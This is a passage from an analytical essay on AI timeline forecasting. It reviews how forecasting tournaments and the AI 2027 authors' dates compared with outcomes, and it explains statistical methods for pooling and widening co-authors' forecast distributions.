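All three outcomes fell outside the range between the two medians, which would happen 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) if each outcome behaved like one more forecast from the same source. The size of the hydrogen miss is more unusual. The two medians were a dollar apart, and the closer one was three dollars too low. A miss at least three times the gap should happen only about 15% of the time.

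The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on all three questions, which made them more accurate on the olympiad and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. This may be why the two groups had almost identical accuracy over the resolved questions, despite their different views of AI. The largest difference in accuracy between any two groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

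The olympiad is the closest match to the AI 2027 forecasts, because the question was about the date of an AI milestone. The medians were about five years apart, the same distance as between Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033. The outcome came five years before the earlier one. A reader who took the gap as a measure of the uncertainty would have expected AI to win gold in the early 2030s and would have been surprised by 2025. A reader who looked at the stated probabilities would have been surprised too, though less so in the experts' case:

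| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The outcomes were inside both groups' distributions but far from the middle.

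The tournament's forecasters had a recent warning, at least about MATH. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of several AI benchmarks. Those forecasts put the best score on MATH at about 13% by mid-2022, and it reached 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, results in Steinhardt's contests fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The 50% score came out while the tournament was running, and participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October 2022, but their forecasts were still too low.

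The same review reports that Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the prediction site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while the superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

The tournament also asked about the inputs to AI progress, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the answers with the assumptions of a model of AI timelines. Participants gave five quantiles, from 5% to 95%, so their forecasts include their uncertainty. Before the forecast period ended, the best estimate of how much computation a dollar actually buys was already above the top of the superforecasters' typical 90% range. By then, their central forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 had also proved too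 low.

However, the tournament's forecasters did well on most of the ordinary questions. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

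### LEAP's first outcomes

Most of the dated questions in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, concern 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few have outcomes yet. One early result came sooner than most panelists expected. In 2025, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and the middle half of the experts' estimates for 2030 ranged from 10% to 50%.

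In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes this as only the second Millennium problem to be solved. Mathematicians argued over the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied the allegations.

Two months later, a second case made that argument irrelevant to the forecast. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's model Claude and credited it with a crucial suggestion late in the proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes the proof as a library of about 17 million lines of code. Two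 organizations that support Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, endorsed it the next day.

The outcome of a yes-or-no forecast can change how much a reader trusts each expert, but it can't fall outside a range of percentages as a cost can, since 10% and 50% both allow for either result. If one expert gave an event a 50% chance of happening by 2030, another gave it 10%, and it happened, the first had considered it five times as likely. A reader who found the two equally credible beforehand should now favor the first by five to one on similar questions.

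The panel's wide range for 2030 was useful because it showed a reader in 2025 that some well-informed people thought a solution was as likely as not, which the median of 20% did not show. Still, at least three-quarters of the experts put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 50% or less, and it came more than three years before then. One event to which the median expert gave a 10% chance is not much evidence against the panel, because such events should happen one time in ten.

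The second early result comes from a survey that LEAP ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP asked for the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system would complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

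On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecast is for the best result of the year, which can only go up. So the public's median was already too low, and the other two medians would be too low once any system beat Mythos by about 13%.

The three medians were only half an hour apart and imply similar assumptions. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between the start of the survey and the end of December requires a doubling about every seven months, the long-run rate METR published in March 2025. At the starting rate in AI 2027's April 2025 model, a doubling every four and a half months, 1.5 hours would become about 5.5 by the end of the year. The same rate applied from the Mythos result in May gives about ten hours. Both figures are well above all three medians, so the forecasters may have been close because they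 used the same published trend.

Ten hours would also pass the eight-hour threshold in a longer-range forecast sooner than predicted. The median expert expected AI to first complete an eight-hour task with 80% success in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on that question, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had expected slower progress on AI. A fixed correction for superforecasters' caution would have helped in 2022 but might have been a mistake on this question four years later.

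The superforecasters have also revised their forecasts of AI's long-run effects more than the experts have. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale of technological importance on which credit cards rank 7 and the rise of humans ranks 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups halved, to 0.17 points, before any outcome could show which was more accurate. Three-quarters of the participants changed their answer by no more than a point, so most of the change came from small revisions.

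### Do wider gaps go with larger errors?

The tournament's two climate questions fit the idea that wide gaps between forecasts are a sign of large errors. The hydrogen medians differed by a factor of 1.3, and the closer one was off by a factor of 1.7. The carbon capture medians differed by a factor of 1.9, and the closer one was off by a factor of 32. But carbon capture was also a tiny, new industry where one delayed plant could change the total, so the question was clearly hard even without looking at the forecasts.

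LEAP's results are mixed. The experts disagreed a lot about the Millennium problems, and most were too pessimistic. The groups agreed closely about task length, and by May the best result had passed one of their three medians and come within half an hour of the other two. In RAND's study, the middle half of the panel's answers spanned twenty years for fusion and eight for translators, and only fusion had a clear, large error. These comparisons are too few to show a pattern, and some measure the gap between two groups' medians while others measure the spread of individual answers.

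A proper test would put the spread and the error for every resolved question on a common scale and check whether they rise together. The 38 tournament questions would still be a small sample, because detecting a correlation of 0.3, about what a perfect weather ensemble can have, takes around 85 independent forecasts, and many of the tournament questions are related to one another.

### What a few chosen cases can prove

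Surprises attract attention, so the cases people remember are not a fair sample. The Forecasting Research Institute picked out the AI and climate results because the forecasters got them badly wrong. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The forecasters' answers to most of those were nearly right, and so was a prediction of no change. Someone who read only about the olympiad and hydrogen would underrate the tournament.

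The four AI results also count for less than four separate failures, because the rapid improvement of large language models probably drove all of them. Using the superforecasters' average probabilities, the chance of all four outcomes was about 3 in 100,000 if they were independent. If they shared a single cause, it could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome. For the domain experts, the two figures are about 0.2% and 8.6%. The record fits either a reasonably calibrated group that met one large surprise or a group that was far too confident, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which.

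AI 2027's intervals for several milestones amount to little more than one test. The same problem limits what the Steinhardt contests add to the tournament, because their benchmarks overlapped and the same wave of language models drove the scores up.

Forecasters can differ by less than their shared error. On the hydrogen question, two groups' medians were a dollar apart, and both missed by three dollars or more in the same direction. No single correction for direction would work across the cases, because forecasters expected too much from fusion, hydrogen and carbon capture, and too little from wind power and AI benchmarks. Lifland had added a margin to the AI 2027 model's dates to allow for what it left out, but he had no general rule for which way to adjust them.

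Because few long-range forecasts can be checked yet, some people hope to identify good forecasters by testing them on near-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. In the 2022 tournament, giving more weight to the most accurate participants would have barely changed the overall estimate of extinction risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

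Near-term accuracy may still be useful for judging long-range forecasts despite that result, because nobody yet knows which participants were right about the long run. The first partial answer will come in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

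## Combining the estimates and deciding how wide to make the result

Someone preparing for the Automated Coder needs a single forecast. The three medians the authors gave in August 2026 average to December 2028. That average doesn't show how wide the combined forecast should be, and the usual methods of combining whole forecasts differ mainly in the width they produce.

### Three ways to pool

Suppose Osei and Brandt forecast how many years another tunnel will take. Both forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 years, but Osei's mean is 3 years and Brandt's is 9.

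The linear pool averages their probabilities. If Fᵢ(x) is the chance forecaster i gives to the tunnel being finished within x years, the pool of n forecasters is:

F(x) = [F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n

*Quantile averaging* averages their dates. If Qᵢ(p) is the time by which forecaster i reaches probability p, the combined time is:

Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies their probability curves and takes the nth root. If fᵢ(x) is the height of forecaster i's curve at x years, the combined curve is:

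f(x) = c × [f₁(x) × … × fₙ(x)]^(1/n)

The constant c scales the curve so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

All three rules give a mean of 6 years. The linear pool's variance is the average of the two individual variances, 4, plus the variance of the two means, 9, so its standard deviation is the square root of 13, or 3.6 years. Its curve has two humps, near 3 and 9 years. In quantile averaging, Osei's 10% point of 0.4 years and Brandt's of 6.4 average to 3.4. Doing the same at every other level produces a bell curve centered on 6 years with a standard deviation of 2. The logarithmic pool gives the same curve, because multiplying two equally wide bell curves and taking the square root produces another of the same width halfway between them.

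The six-year gap between the engineers' means therefore has no effect on the width in the last two methods. If Brandt's mean were 90 years instead of 9, the standard deviation of the result would still be 2 years. The result can also give a particular outcome a higher probability than either engineer did. Osei and Brandt each gave a 14% chance to a building time between 5 and 7 years, and the average of their quantiles gives it 38%.

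The three rules differ in other ways when the forecasts are less alike. In the middle column below, the means are still 3 and 9, but Osei's standard deviation is 1 and Brandt's is 3. In the last column, Osei thinks there is a 20% chance that the client will cancel the tunnel, and Brandt thinks there is no chance.

| Rule | Equal widths | Osei's forecast narrower | Combined chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
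| Linear pool | Mean 6, SD 3.6 | Mean 6, SD 3.7 | 10% |
| Quantile averaging | Mean 6, SD 2 | Mean 6, SD 2 | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool | Mean 6, SD 2 | Mean 3.6, SD 1.3 | 0% |

The logarithmic pool is pulled towards the more confident forecasters, and it gives an outcome zero probability if any forecaster does. Quantile averaging has the opposite fault. An infinite date averaged with any other date is still infinite, so the most pessimistic forecaster sets the probability of "never". For a technology that may not arrive, only the linear pool handles that probability sensibly, by averaging it across forecasters.

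Quantile averages also depend on whether time is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. In August 2026, the authors' 90% dates for the Automated Coder were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, which average to 2050. Averaging the waiting times on a logarithmic scale, which is reasonable when the wait could be three years or forty, gives 2042. The linear pool avoids this choice because it averages probabilities, which are the same on either scale.

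### When to keep the disagreement

The linear pool is right when one of the authors has the correct distribution and the reader can't tell which. Quantile averaging makes sense when every author has the right width but a slightly misplaced center, since it averages the centers and leaves the width alone. The logarithmic pool has an advantage for people who update often, because when new evidence bears on everyone's forecast in the same way, it gives the same answer whether they pool or update first.

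Statisticians mainly criticize the linear pool for being too wide. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), which deals with forecasts of when something will happen, cites a proof by Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan that the linear pool of two calibrated forecasts is not calibrated. Krüger shows that if every forecaster's stated uncertainty is realistic, the pool's variance exceeds its actual squared error, on average, by twice the disagreement. The disagreement counts twice because it adds to the pool's stated variance and also makes the average forecast better than a typical individual one.

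Osei, Brandt and Ferreira's forecasts of 4, 6 and 11 years had an average variance of 20.3 and a disagreement of 8.7, so their pool had a variance of 29. If disagreement of that size is usual for them and all three are well calibrated, the squared error of their average forecast should be about 11.7, the average variance minus the disagreement. The pool's standard deviation is then 5.4 years, when 3.4 would be enough. Quantile averaging gives 4.3 if the forecasts are bell curves, which is still too wide. Krüger proves that quantile averaging doesn't preserve full calibration either.

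The best-known case for averaging quantiles comes from Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They proved that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. When they tested both on the American economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, averaging quantiles did better, even where the linear pool was already overconfident. This is surprising, because a narrower forecast ought to make overconfidence worse. They say the shape of the averaged distribution makes it possible.

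In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) got nearly the opposite result from 49 expert panels on subjects such as volcanoes, ice sheets and food safety. For each panel, he compared the combined forecasts with the true answers to the calibration questions. A standard test at the 5% level would reject the quantile average as miscalibrated in 28 of the 49 studies, and in 15 of them even at the 0.1% level. At the 5% level, it would reject the equally weighted linear pool in two. The quantile average was about twice as informative as the linear pool, but it was too often wrong.

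The two results probably differ because the forecasters were different. Only 140 of the 530 experts in Cooke's studies would pass the 5% test on their own. When most individual intervals are too narrow, quantile averaging discards the disagreement that would have made the combined interval wide enough. Cooke also found nothing visible in advance, such as the number of experts, that reliably predicted where quantile averaging would fail. He is not neutral, because he invented the performance weights that did best in his comparison, but those weights don't affect the comparison between the two unweighted averages.

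*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) lists mixed results from other fields. Averaging probabilities did better in two studies of electricity prices, averaging quantiles did better in a third, and the choice made little difference for wave heights. On a graph of the forecasters' cumulative probabilities, averaging probabilities (the linear pool) means averaging vertically, and averaging quantiles means averaging horizontally. Taylor and Meng's compromise is to average along a slanted line, using the slant that would have scored best in the past. This method can't choose a slant for forecasts of the Automated Coder's arrival, because there are no past outcomes to score them against.

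For co-authors with a long-range forecast, I would therefore use the linear pool by default. The record of long-range forecasts suggests that each author's interval is more likely to be too narrow than too wide, and a gap between their estimates can itself be evidence of this. If Osei and Brandt both had well-calibrated standard deviations of 2 years and made independent errors, their means would be at least 6 years apart only about 3% of the time. If they shared some of their error, such a gap would be even rarer. At least one of them is probably too confident, and quantile averaging would keep the width of their intervals even though the gap gives us reason to doubt it.

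The linear pool widens the forecast only when the authors disagree. If Osei and Brandt both said 6 years, give or take 2, the pool would give the same forecast, even if both had badly misread the geology.

Quantile averaging is useful for a different task, which Cooke calls interpolation. Suppose experts have given distributions for how widely a pollutant spreads 10 km and 20 km downwind, and someone needs one for 15 km. The linear pool is meant for combining rival answers to one question, so here it can come out wider than the distribution at 20 km, which makes no sense. Averaging the quantiles gives a distribution between the two. A reader could do the same with one author's dates for two milestones to estimate the date of a milestone between them.

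### The median at every level

With three or more authors, one can also take the median of their probabilities at each date. Taylor and Meng point out that this gives the same distribution as taking the median of their dates at each probability, so there is no need to choose between averaging probabilities and averaging dates. For the August 2026 forecasts, the median dates are January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050 at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. These are Brendan Halstead's dates, because his date was in the middle, or tied for it, at every level.

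The linear pool's median protects against an extreme forecast. If Ferreira joined Osei and Brandt with a forecast of 300 years, the average of their medians would jump from 6 years to 104, while the linear pool's median would rise only to 9. Extreme forecasts are common enough to matter. In Cooke's 49 studies, the typical error was 63% of the true value for the averaged medians and 43% for the linear pool's median, and a few very large errors made the averaged medians' mean error far larger than the pool's. Cooke's later paper, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), argues that experts' errors have such fat tails that the average of their point forecasts may never converge as more experts join.

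The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how far away the other authors' estimates are. If Lifland had put his 90% date in 2270 instead of 2070, the combined forecast would be the same.

### How much weight each author gets

All these formulas can give some forecasters more weight than others. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* sets out the standard problem of choosing weights that minimize the error of the weighted average when each estimate is right on average but the sizes of their errors differ. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one divided by each estimate's error variance. Suppose Osei's forecasts typically miss by 2 years and Brandt's by 4. The variances are 4 and 16, so Osei gets 80% of the weight and Brandt 20%. The combined forecast has a typical error of 1.8 years, compared with 2.2 for equal weights.

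The gain is small even though Osei's errors are half the size of Brandt's, and the calculation assumes that the client knows this ratio. In practice the client has to estimate the variances from past forecasts. Lahiri and colleagues cite many studies in which the simple average did as well as the supposedly optimal weights, possibly because the estimates of the weights were so noisy. According to Krüger, equal weights are the best fixed weights if the forecasters are equally accurate on average and every pair differs by the same amount on average. With two forecasters there is only one pair, so the second condition always holds, and a reader with no reason to think either co-author is more accurate should weight them equally.

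Equal weights can be given to each row of the table or to each person. The April 2025 medians for the superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, whose figure pooled three people's forecasts. Weighting each row equally gives an average of early 2030, while weighting each person equally gives the middle of 2031. Weighting by person is better if FutureSearch's three forecasters worked separately, and weighting by row is better if they mostly deferred to one another.

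Weighting experts by past performance requires a set of resolved questions similar to the one being forecast. Performance weights produced the best combined score in 40 of Cooke's 49 studies. He used the same questions to set the weights and to score them, which inflates their scores, but the weights had also done well in his earlier tests on held-back questions. The AI 2027 authors have no comparable record of forecasting dates several years away.

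Weighting each forecast by its stated precision would instead let authors in effect set their own weights. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder in August 2026 was about thirteen times as wide as Kokotajlo's. Weights based on the inverse squares of those widths would count Kokotajlo's forecast nearly 180 times as heavily as Lifland's. That would be reasonable if narrower intervals meant smaller errors, but they did not among economists forecasting growth more than a year ahead. The logarithmic pool also favors narrower intervals, even if no one chooses to weight them more heavily, which is a good reason to avoid it for co-authors whose intervals differ this much.

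### Pushing the average outwards

An average of probabilities can also be too cautious. If Osei and Brandt each strike wet ground in a separate test hole, both go from a 50% chance of clay to 80%. Their average is then 80%, but the two holes together justify 94%. *Extremizing* corrects for this by moving the average further from the starting point.

The correction depends on how much of the evidence is separate. Each wet hole multiplies the odds of clay by four, so two holes take them from 1:1 to 16:1, or 94%. If Osei and Brandt had both looked at the same hole, the correct estimate would be 80% (odds of 4:1), and extremizing it would count the hole twice.

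The same is true of dates. Suppose similar tunnels take 8 years on average, and two engineers each have evidence pointing to 4 years. Each engineer's evidence is about as informative as the record of similar tunnels, so each forecasts 6 years. If their evidence is separate, the best combined forecast is the average of 8, 4 and 4, or 5.3 years. If they read the same report, it is still 6 years.

Co-authors are much closer to the second case. They have read the same METR measurements, run the same model, and had months to tell each other what they knew privately, so each forecast already reflects most of the evidence that any of them had. Extremizing is meant for forecasters who haven't shared their evidence, so it doesn't suit co-authors.

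If the three methods for dating the Automated Coder had been fully independent and equally uncertain, their agreement in August would have justified dividing the standard deviation by the square root of three, a cut of about 40%. Kokotajlo became only "slightly more confident", which is consistent with the methods sharing a model and one person's guesses.

### Correcting for shared information

The opposite problem arises when forecasters have some private evidence but all rely on the same public source. The average then counts the public source many times and each piece of private evidence only once. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, address this by asking each person for both a best estimate and a guess at the average estimate everyone else will give.

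Suppose many engineers have read a survey that points to a building time of 10 years. Each also has a private clue, and these clues average 6 years, which is the truth. Each engineer gives the survey and their own clue equal weight, so the average forecast is 8. To guess what the others will forecast, each engineer gives half the weight to the survey and half to the others' private clues. They haven't seen those clues, so they use their own forecast instead. These guesses average 9 (half of 10 plus half of 8).

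The guesses are closer to the survey than the forecasts are, so the survey must lie on the guesses' side of the forecasts, and the correction is to move the other way. The simplest version, the *minimal pivot*, moves the average forecast by the distance between the two averages, from 8 to 7. In the model, this is always in the right direction and never too far, because the full correction is that distance divided by the weight the engineers give to private evidence. That weight is one half here, so the full correction is 2 years, but the client wouldn't know the weight. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a larger step. In this model, doubling the minimal pivot never makes the average worse, and here it happens to give the full correction, to 6.

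In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley tested the method in three experiments. One varied how much information people shared, and the other two used real-world forecasts. The minimal pivot could significantly outperform the plain average, but it doesn't help everywhere. When people estimated how biased a coin was, Palley and Soll found that it helped most for nearly fair coins and less for coins that nearly always landed on the same side.

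The method doesn't work once co-authors have seen each other's dates. Each then knows the others' average exactly, and the average of those averages equals the average forecast, so the correction is always zero. To use the method, a group would have to collect each author's own date and their guess at the others' average before its first discussion, and three authors would give a very rough estimate.

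The correction also can't fix a survey that misled everyone. If no engineer has private evidence, they all forecast 10 years and expect the others to say 10, so the correction is again zero, whether the survey is right or not.

### Widening for what the model leaves out

A forecast has to include a deliberate allowance for error that every author shares. The AI 2027 authors have made this allowance in several ways, with different effects.

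In August 2026 each author chose weights for the three methods of dating the Automated Coder, with the most weight on coding uplift. Lifland and colleagues ran the model separately for each method and mixed the results in those proportions. This is a linear pool of methods instead of people, and like any linear pool, it is wider than a single method only where the methods disagree. The three methods gave similar dates, so mixing them added little width.

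Lifland has usually moved the date instead. In April 2025 the benchmarks-and-gaps model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he gave 2030. In August 2026 he again moved his date later than the model's, partly to allow for unknown mistakes and partly because he suspected a shortage of training data would slow progress. He allowed less for mistakes this time because he thought the new model was much better tested.

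The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the probabilities to 60% and 80%. This is close to giving the model seven-eighths of the weight and the remaining eighth to a scenario in which the model is wrong and the Automated Coder arrives after 2035. Thinking about widening this way is useful because the reader can judge whether one-eighth is a sensible chance that the model is badly wrong. Lowering the probabilities by about ten percentage points moved his 90% date from about 2035 to 2050.

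Halstead added probability only to later dates, but the next surprise, the speedup of November 2026, was in the other direction. Even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast had given it less than a 4% chance. Allowing for model error in both directions would have worked better. If a reader gives one-eighth of the weight to another view of AI progress, and that view puts the chance of the speedup at 30%, the pooled probability rises from 4% to about 7%.

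Even the 4% was useful. To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the observed speedup. In those futures, the median arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, and it was later when they also required a smaller speedup in May. They could do this because the August distributions were wide enough to include such futures. With a narrower model, no futures would have matched, and they would have had to start again.

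### The Charney range

A well-known allowance of this kind comes from climate science. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The panel relied mainly on two groups' climate models. Syukuro Manabe's gave about 2°C and James Hansen's about 4°C. The panel took 3°C as its best estimate and, by Manabe's later account, Charney added half a degree at each end as a reasonable margin of error, which made the range 1.5 to 4.5°C.

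The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, and put it back in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. After four decades of much better evidence, the best estimate matched the original panel's, and the likely range was well inside the original one.

Taking the gap between two experts' estimates and adding a little deserves only part of the credit for the Charney range's apparent success. The panel could also draw on physics. Doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by a little over 1°C before feedbacks such as extra water vapor, and there were good reasons to expect the feedbacks to be positive, so a figure much below 1.5°C was unlikely. Later assessors also knew the Charney range and may have been slow to depart from it. Nobody has observed the true value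 yet, and the panel attached no clear probability to its range, so we can't say whether the range was too wide or about right.

Charney's method would work badly on the April 2025 forecasts. It extended the range beyond each estimate by a quarter of the gap between them. The medians of 2028 and 2033 were five years apart, so a similar margin would give a range from late 2026 to early 2034, yet all three parties put at least a 10% chance on a date after 2040. Charney's two models estimated a quantity with known physical limits, and no such limit applies to how long an invention can take.

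### Counting the same uncertainty twice

Whether a reader should widen co-authors' combined forecast to account for their shared errors depends on what the authors' intervals already include.

In the earlier example, three engineers share an error with a standard deviation of 4 years, and each has a separate error with a standard deviation of 2 years. The true typical error of their average is 4.2 years. If they include the shared error, each states a variance of 20, and the linear pool's variance will be about 22.7 on average, for a standard deviation of 4.8 years, which is already slightly too wide. A reader who adds the shared variance of 16 again gets 6.2 years, about one and a half times the true error. But if the engineers publish model outputs that cover only their own errors, the pool's standard deviation is 2.6 years, and adding the shared variance brings it to 4.8 years, much closer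 to the true 4.2.

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published both model outputs and all-things-considered forecasts, so readers can tell which they are using. The model outputs still need an allowance for model error, which the all-things-considered forecasts already include. A single forecast can also contain more than one allowance. Lifland allowed for unforeseen obstacles inside the benchmarks-and-gaps model, then moved his final date later in case the model was missing something. The two allowances may cover different errors, since a model can leave out a step and also be the wrong kind of model, but an author who makes both should be able to say what each one covers.

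Lahiri and colleagues argue that a policymaker should measure the uncertainty of a combined forecast by the error of a typical forecaster picked at random, which includes the disagreement, rather than by the smaller error of the average forecast. The choice rarely matters much for co-authors. In the example with the shared error, a typical engineer's error is 4.5 years and the average forecast's is 4.2 years.

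| Situation | How to combine | How wide to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors favor rival models, or their gap is large compared with their intervals | Linear pool, equal weights | Keep the disagreement |
| Any author gives a real chance of "never" | Linear pool | Report that chance separately |
| One author's dates are far from everyone else's | Median at each level | Check that the result hasn't hidden a serious minority view |
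| Intervals are bare model outputs | Linear pool | Give some weight, perhaps an eighth, to the model being badly wrong in either direction |
| Intervals are all-things-considered forecasts | Linear pool | Add nothing, unless the authors' record shows that their intervals are too narrow |
| Authors nearly agree and share a model | Any rule gives much the same date | Ignore the agreement, and check that someone has allowed for shared error |
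| Authors have a good record of calibrated forecasts at the same range | Quantile averaging, or weights from the record | Narrower than the linear pool |
| Forecasters have separate evidence and haven't talked | Average, then extremize, or ask for guesses about the others and pivot | Narrower than a typical individual forecast |

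## Publishing the disagreement and checking it as dates move

Readers can't recover the authors' separate forecasts from a pooled one, so a joint report should print both. For each author, it should give at least the 10%, 50% and 90% dates and the probability that the event never happens. For the pooled forecast, it should give the rule and weights used to combine them. It should also state the exact event, any conditions, and the day the authors settled their numbers.

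In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a chart of all three authors' distributions for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo put the chance that it arrives by January 2030 at almost 90%, Halstead at 60% and Lifland at 50%. An equally weighted linear pool gives about two-thirds, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know how far apart the authors were.

The report should also list the inputs that the authors dispute, with everyone's values. In August, one disputed input was how quickly AI systems' *research taste*, their judgement about which experiments to run, improves as AI advances. On the model's scale, Lifland's median was 2.3, Halstead's 2.69 and Kokotajlo's 3. Lifland had raised his from 2.1 because of an unpublished test by P-Zero Research, while Kokotajlo kept his because it was already the highest. The authors could have predicted much of how they would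 respond to the test. For each disputed input, every author can write down which result would change their value, and by roughly how much.

Naming milestones that would settle a disagreement can be difficult. When a reader of the August update asked which ones would settle the difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland, Lifland discussed how best to measure the gap and agreed that its persistence was somewhat concerning, but he didn't name a milestone.

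Predictions about the next year or two help for the same reason. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a forecast at all, but its author wished the company had defined its terms better and included intermediate predictions. If each co-author published probabilities for a dozen near-term questions, readers could check them long before an Automated Coder arrives.

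Printing several dates can confuse the public, and one reader suggested that a group speaking as a single body needs a simpler message. The group can use a pooled median as its headline, as long as it prints the authors' own dates alongside and labels the dates clearly enough to prevent the kind of mix-up newspapers made in January 2026.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's latest median dates for AGI, defined as TED-AI, at each point. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, which treats a forecast that gives only a year as the middle of that year. The April 2026 dates include the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in its Q1 2026 update.

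| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | 8 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | 3.5 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 |
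| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | 4 |

In November 2026 the authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. An author in the middle of that range had a median around the end of 2027, close to Kokotajlo's in April 2025.

Between 2021 and April 2025 Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier and Kokotajlo's one year earlier, so Lifland's moves account for all of the convergence. Some of them followed clear evidence. In December 2024, early versions of the timelines model gave sooner dates than he had expected, and RE-Bench scores were higher than he would have guessed. But he has forgotten exactly why he moved in January 2024 and again in the middle of that year, though he thinks time spent with people who expected AGI sooner contributed to the second move. Those two moves make up 15 of the 29 years. Without knowing why a date moved, readers can't tell whether a shrinking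 gap reflects evidence or social influence, so a joint report should give the reason for each revision when the authors make it.

The April 2026 update did this well by distinguishing a shared response to data from one person's judgement. Both authors shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, partly because METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo alone also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, that cut brings his forecast forward by about six months.

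Some movement in forecasts is only noise. In a comment on the same AI Futures Project update, an outside forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked his numbers and decided he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He said his views weren't very stable on reflection.

A gap of the same size can also mean something different as the dates move. In April 2025 Lifland's median was about twice as far away as Kokotajlo's, and a year later it was well over twice as far, although the gap had grown by only a year. Lifland doesn't think the ratio is the right measure, because forecasts of one day and ten days would call for much the same action. He doesn't favour the plain difference either, because a year matters more when the event is close.

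### What the joint moves reveal

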